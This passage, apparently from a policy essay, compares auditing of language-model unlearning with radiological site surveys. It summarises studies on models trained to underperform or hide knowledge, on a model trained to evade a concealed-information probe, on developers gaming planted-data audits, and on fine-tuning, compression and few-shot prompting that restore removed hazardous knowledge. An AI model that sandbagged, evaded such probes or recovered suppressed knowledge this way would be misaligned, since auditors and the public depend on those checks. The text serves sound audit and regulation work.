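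Calibration can also predict sensitivity well and still give the wrong sample size. Shihab and colleagues estimated efficacy in advance, and their estimates explained 83 to 98 percent of the variation in how often their audits later succeeded. However, the numbers of questions they calculated from those estimates were wrong in all nine cases they checked directly. Simulating the actual test gave numbers that were large enough. In their six-case audit, the seen and unseen texts also came from different collections, so the detector may partly have responded to a difference in subject matter. A site survey has the same problem when its reference area is badly matched to the site.

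Planting can also test the removal method. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) add a random half of a set of data batches to a model's training data, use the unlearning method to remove them, and guess from the final model which half they added. If nothing remains, about half the guesses are right. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on ε, a measure of how far the method falls short of perfect removal. An ε guarantee means that no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with the unlearned model as with a reference model that never had the data, or vice versa. An ε of 0.1 allows a difference of about 10 percent. For several popular methods, the lower bound was often above 50. An ε of 50 allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is practically no guarantee. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds.

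The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues can refute a claim of removal but cannot confirm one, because a poor guesser also produces a small bound. As in Scenario B, a weak test favors the developer. The audit also requires many rounds of training, which was practical in their experiments with an image classifier and Shakespeare text but would not be for a leading language model. They also cite evidence that a dishonest provider can game checks that rely on planted markers. A developer who knows which items are planted could remove only those, and the audit would then be no more informative than the clean soil samples from Hunters Point.

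Planting knowledge in a model to test auditors is still worth requiring, because an auditor who misses it has no basis for declaring a model clean. Finding it shows that the auditor can detect that kind of knowledge, though perhaps not the kind that matters most.

### Knowledge that a model does not show

Cesium emits the same gamma rays whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model can give a wrong answer even when the right one can still be identified from its internal activity. This can happen because someone trained the model to underperform or because the unlearning changed little except its output.

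Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looks for this with a method based on the concealed information test from criminal investigation. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto starts with questions the model answers correctly under normal conditions and records its internal activity at the end of each answer option. The average difference in activity between the right and wrong options gives a direction. For a new question, Dingeto takes the option whose activity lies furthest along this direction as the one the model recognizes. Ten correctly answered questions were enough to find a usable direction.

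Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The method still identified the right answer 70 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 percent on questions the models could not answer correctly and 25 percent for guessing. The table gives results for altered models. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, and NPO trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely.

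| Alteration | Right answer recognized | Same measure on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to underperform | 85% | 30% |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Locked with a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Safeguard that disrupts harmful answers | 90% | about 30% |
| RMU, Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 35% |
| RMU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 35% |
| NPO, Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 35% |

Dingeto's summary gives 85 to 93 percent for concealed knowledge but omits the 63 percent for the model that imitated a weaker one. The omission matters because Taylor and colleagues also found models that imitate weaker ones harder to detect. For the Gemma model after RMU, the 95 percent confidence interval is 30 to 49 percent, so some recognition may remain. In a third model, recognition fell only from 91 percent to 46 percent with RMU and to 51 percent with NPO.

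The method needs a list of candidate answers, and its alarm for concealment also needs the original model for comparison. The alarm was tested on pairs of questions, one whose answer the model was concealing and one the model could not answer. It ranked them correctly 72 percent of the time for Dingeto's own underperforming model, and 89 and 85 percent for two models that others had built. Dingeto then trained a model specifically to evade the test. Its recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, although it could still answer 71 percent correctly when given its trigger. The test therefore depends on the developer not having trained against it, which a regulator would have to check separately. Dingeto notes that the test cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, but a certificate of removal does not need that distinction.

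Goel and colleagues estimate residual knowledge by training one simple classifier on the original model and another on the unlearned model, and requiring the two to agree. Information that only the original model reveals counts as unlearned. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether a text belonged to the forget set, contains at most one bit of information. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, tested on the TOFU benchmark's invented authors. SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO.

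| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raises error on the forget set) | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference (also protects the retain set) | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The unlearning methods SimNPO and RMU have almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. Across three model families, residual knowledge correlated with the success of attempts to undo the unlearning at 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

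The estimates are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. By the paper's equations, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, which is the same for every unlearning method. But the sum is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so at least one sum is off by 0.13 bits or more. An error of that size may not change the ranking of the methods, but it is larger than RMU's whole residual and would matter a great deal to a pass-or-fail limit. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they test only membership in the forget set, only in English, and only on facts added to a finished model.

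Both audits give RMU the best marks. Neither looks at what happens to the model afterward.

### Knowledge that comes back

The activity of cobalt-60 in a floor falls every year. Suppressed knowledge can return after release, even when nobody is trying to restore it.

One possible cause is compression. To save memory, people often store each weight of a published model in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. If unlearning changes a weight too little to move it to another value, rounding cancels the change. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that the typical change per weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighboring values.

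The other cause is fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further for their own purposes. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models in the same ordinary way, on material from which they had removed the life sciences. The table combines results from the two papers. Scores are the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method, model and subject | Original | After removal | After the later change |
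|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 (compression) |
| NPO, Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 76.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 (compression) |
| SimNPO, Qwen 3 8B, cybersecurity | 53.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 (compression) |
| RMU, Qwen 3.5 35B, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 (fine-tuning) |
| RMU, Qwen 3.5 35B, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 (fine-tuning) |

Sadhu and colleagues' results under compression are mixed, although they call the failure systematic. Half of the lost cybersecurity knowledge came back in the SimNPO case, but several other combinations of method and model showed no recovery or a slightly lower score. With their own method, which forces every change to be large enough to survive rounding, the Llama model's score on the biology questions went from 43.0 to 39.0 percent. The removal lasts, but a good deal of knowledge remains. Gradient ascent had reduced the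 Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test from 60.3 to 23.5 percent, about what guessing would give, so its low biology score mostly reflects general damage to the model.

The fine-tuning result is more serious and undercuts both internal audits. In both, RMU appeared to come close to erasing the knowledge, but on a different model, ordinary training restored most of what RMU had removed. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some knowledge and claims only that the test describes the model at deployment.

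The NRC's limit partly accounts for changes after release, because it applies to the highest annual dose in the first 1,000 years rather than the dose on the day of release. An AI regulator could likewise use the highest score a model reaches under a stated list of foreseeable changes, including common forms of compression and fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues similarly propose comparing removal methods on the model as delivered, after any later training. But predicting changes is harder for an auditor than for a licensee, who can look up a half-life, because the auditor has to try each change and will not think of all of them.

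A user could also fine-tune the model on hazardous material directly. The user would then supply some of the knowledge, much as a new owner might bring radioactive material onto a released site, so it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for all of it. The auditor could give the same training to a reference model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves much faster than the reference model, it probably retained some of the knowledge.

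Some methods resist even this kind of training. Sondej and colleagues trained their unlearned Llama model on hazardous texts that did not overlap with the test questions and recorded the worst result over ten passes through the data. The average probability of the correct answer rose only from 1.7 to 3.3 percent. An attack tailored to their method reached 2.3 percent. They explain that other unlearning methods mostly alter the same internal features that fine-tuning restores, while theirs avoids those features. The result is encouraging, but they tuned every method, including their own, against the same fine-tuning attack they used to score it, so a regulator would want to see an attack that the developer had not prepared for.

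### Removing parts of a model, or leaving data out

Removal should last longer if the part of the model that holds the knowledge is deleted. Jin and colleagues fill special experts with hazardous knowledge and then delete them, which reduced one model's score from 79.4 percent to 64.3 percent. As a check, they instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts, and the model scored 78.9 percent.

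In the paper's main result, the Qwen model's score rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent after fine-tuning, but the researchers fine-tuned it with the hazardous experts still attached and removed them afterward. This order protects a developer who trains the model further before publishing it. A member of the public would start from the model without those experts, and the paper reports much higher scores for that case.

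| Biology score (%) | Qwen 3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After deleting the experts | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| After an additional cleanup with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| After fine-tuning the cleaned model | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

In the first two models, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level after deletion. The simplest explanation is that deletion removed some knowledge permanently and the cleanup only suppressed the rest. On this reading, deletion permanently removed about 20 of the 58 points by which the original Qwen model exceeded guessing. A regulator could therefore ask for the score before any cleanup as well as after it. The Qwen model's score before cleanup, 63 percent, would be far above the 35 percent limit in the worked model test.

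Data filtering avoids the problem of suppressed knowledge, because a model that never learned something has nothing to restore. The best direct evidence comes from Goel and colleagues' retrained models, which had 0.002 to 0.003 bits of residual knowledge, while the best unlearning method left 23 to 45 times as much. But the facts tested were about fictitious authors who appear in no other text, so leaving out a few documents removes every trace of them. Real biology is spread over textbooks, papers and forum posts. If a collection contains 100,000 hazardous documents and a filter catches 98 percent of them, 2,000 remain in the training data. The model may also piece together other hazardous facts from harmless sources.

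Filtering also helps a regulator because it leaves records. Before training begins, an inspector can examine the filter, search the remaining data and test samples of it. These records may be wrong, as a site's history may be, so the regulator would still have to test the model. For published weights, filtering still seems a better basis for a certificate than any unlearning method that only adjusts the weights.

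### Questions are not soil samples

Because a field has boundaries, a survey crew can map it and pick coordinates at random, giving every square meter the same chance of selection, which lets the crew draw conclusions about soil it did not measure. Nobody has a map of everything dangerous that a model might know. People write the test questions they happen to think of, so the error rates in the worked model test apply only to the collection of questions the auditor samples from.

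Questions also tend to come in families. Shihab and colleagues insist on counting near-duplicates and repeated answers to one question as a single item. Suppose an auditor's 225 questions are really 45 questions in five versions each, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of questions is then

225 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 75

If the auditor treated all 225 answers as independent, a model at the limit would pass a test of that strength more than the planned 5 percent of the time.

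Such tests depend on judgment about what to cover, but so do site surveys. Investigators use old records to decide which areas need a survey, and MARSSIM leaves out groundwater and deep soil. A certificate could similarly name the set of questions it covers, provided that the developer has not seen those questions.

Auditors could also estimate how many dangerous items the collection leaves out, using a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams of experts independently list 100 dangerous items each, and 40 items appear on both lists. If the lists were random selections from the same whole, the total would be about 100 × 100 ÷ 40, or 250. Together the teams listed 160 different items, so they would have missed about 90. The true number missed would probably be higher, because both teams will think of the best-known dangers first.

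### Users who look for the worst case

The exposure scenario behind a dose limit describes ordinary life. Even cautious modelers do not assume that a family will search for the most contaminated soil and deliberately ingest it. But someone who wants dangerous information from a model will search for whatever remains and try to extract it.

Averages are therefore much less reassuring for a model than for a site. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always produces a dangerous answer and the others never do. An auditor who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 74 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰), and could correctly report that the average leak rate is below about 0.1 percent. But a user who finds the right wording gets the answer every time and can post it online for everyone else, whereas a resident who finds a hot spot does not raise the neighbors' dose.

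Recovering knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove may not take much skill. Sondej and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt of a Llama model that had undergone unlearning with NPO. It scored 51.1 percent on hazardous biology, against 51.7 percent for the same model without unlearning. When they used their own unlearning method instead of NPO, the score was 0.1 percent.

Site regulators sometimes consider unusual behavior too. The NRC's draft guidance on radioactive particles allows for a person who accidentally picks one up and carries it in a pocket. Regulators can still consider how likely that accident is, but an auditor cannot sensibly put a probability on a determined search for knowledge left in a model.

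The auditor can instead report how much effort the model withstood. For example, the auditor might certify that four specialists with full access to the weights worked for a month and could not raise the score above 35 percent. Manufacturers rate safes similarly, by how many minutes they resist an attack with specified tools. A regulator can learn more from such a rating than from a leak rate about what a determined user could do, but the rating depends on the attackers' skill and the methods they know. If someone publishes a better method a year later, the owner of a safe can replace it, but the developer of a published model cannot recall the copies.
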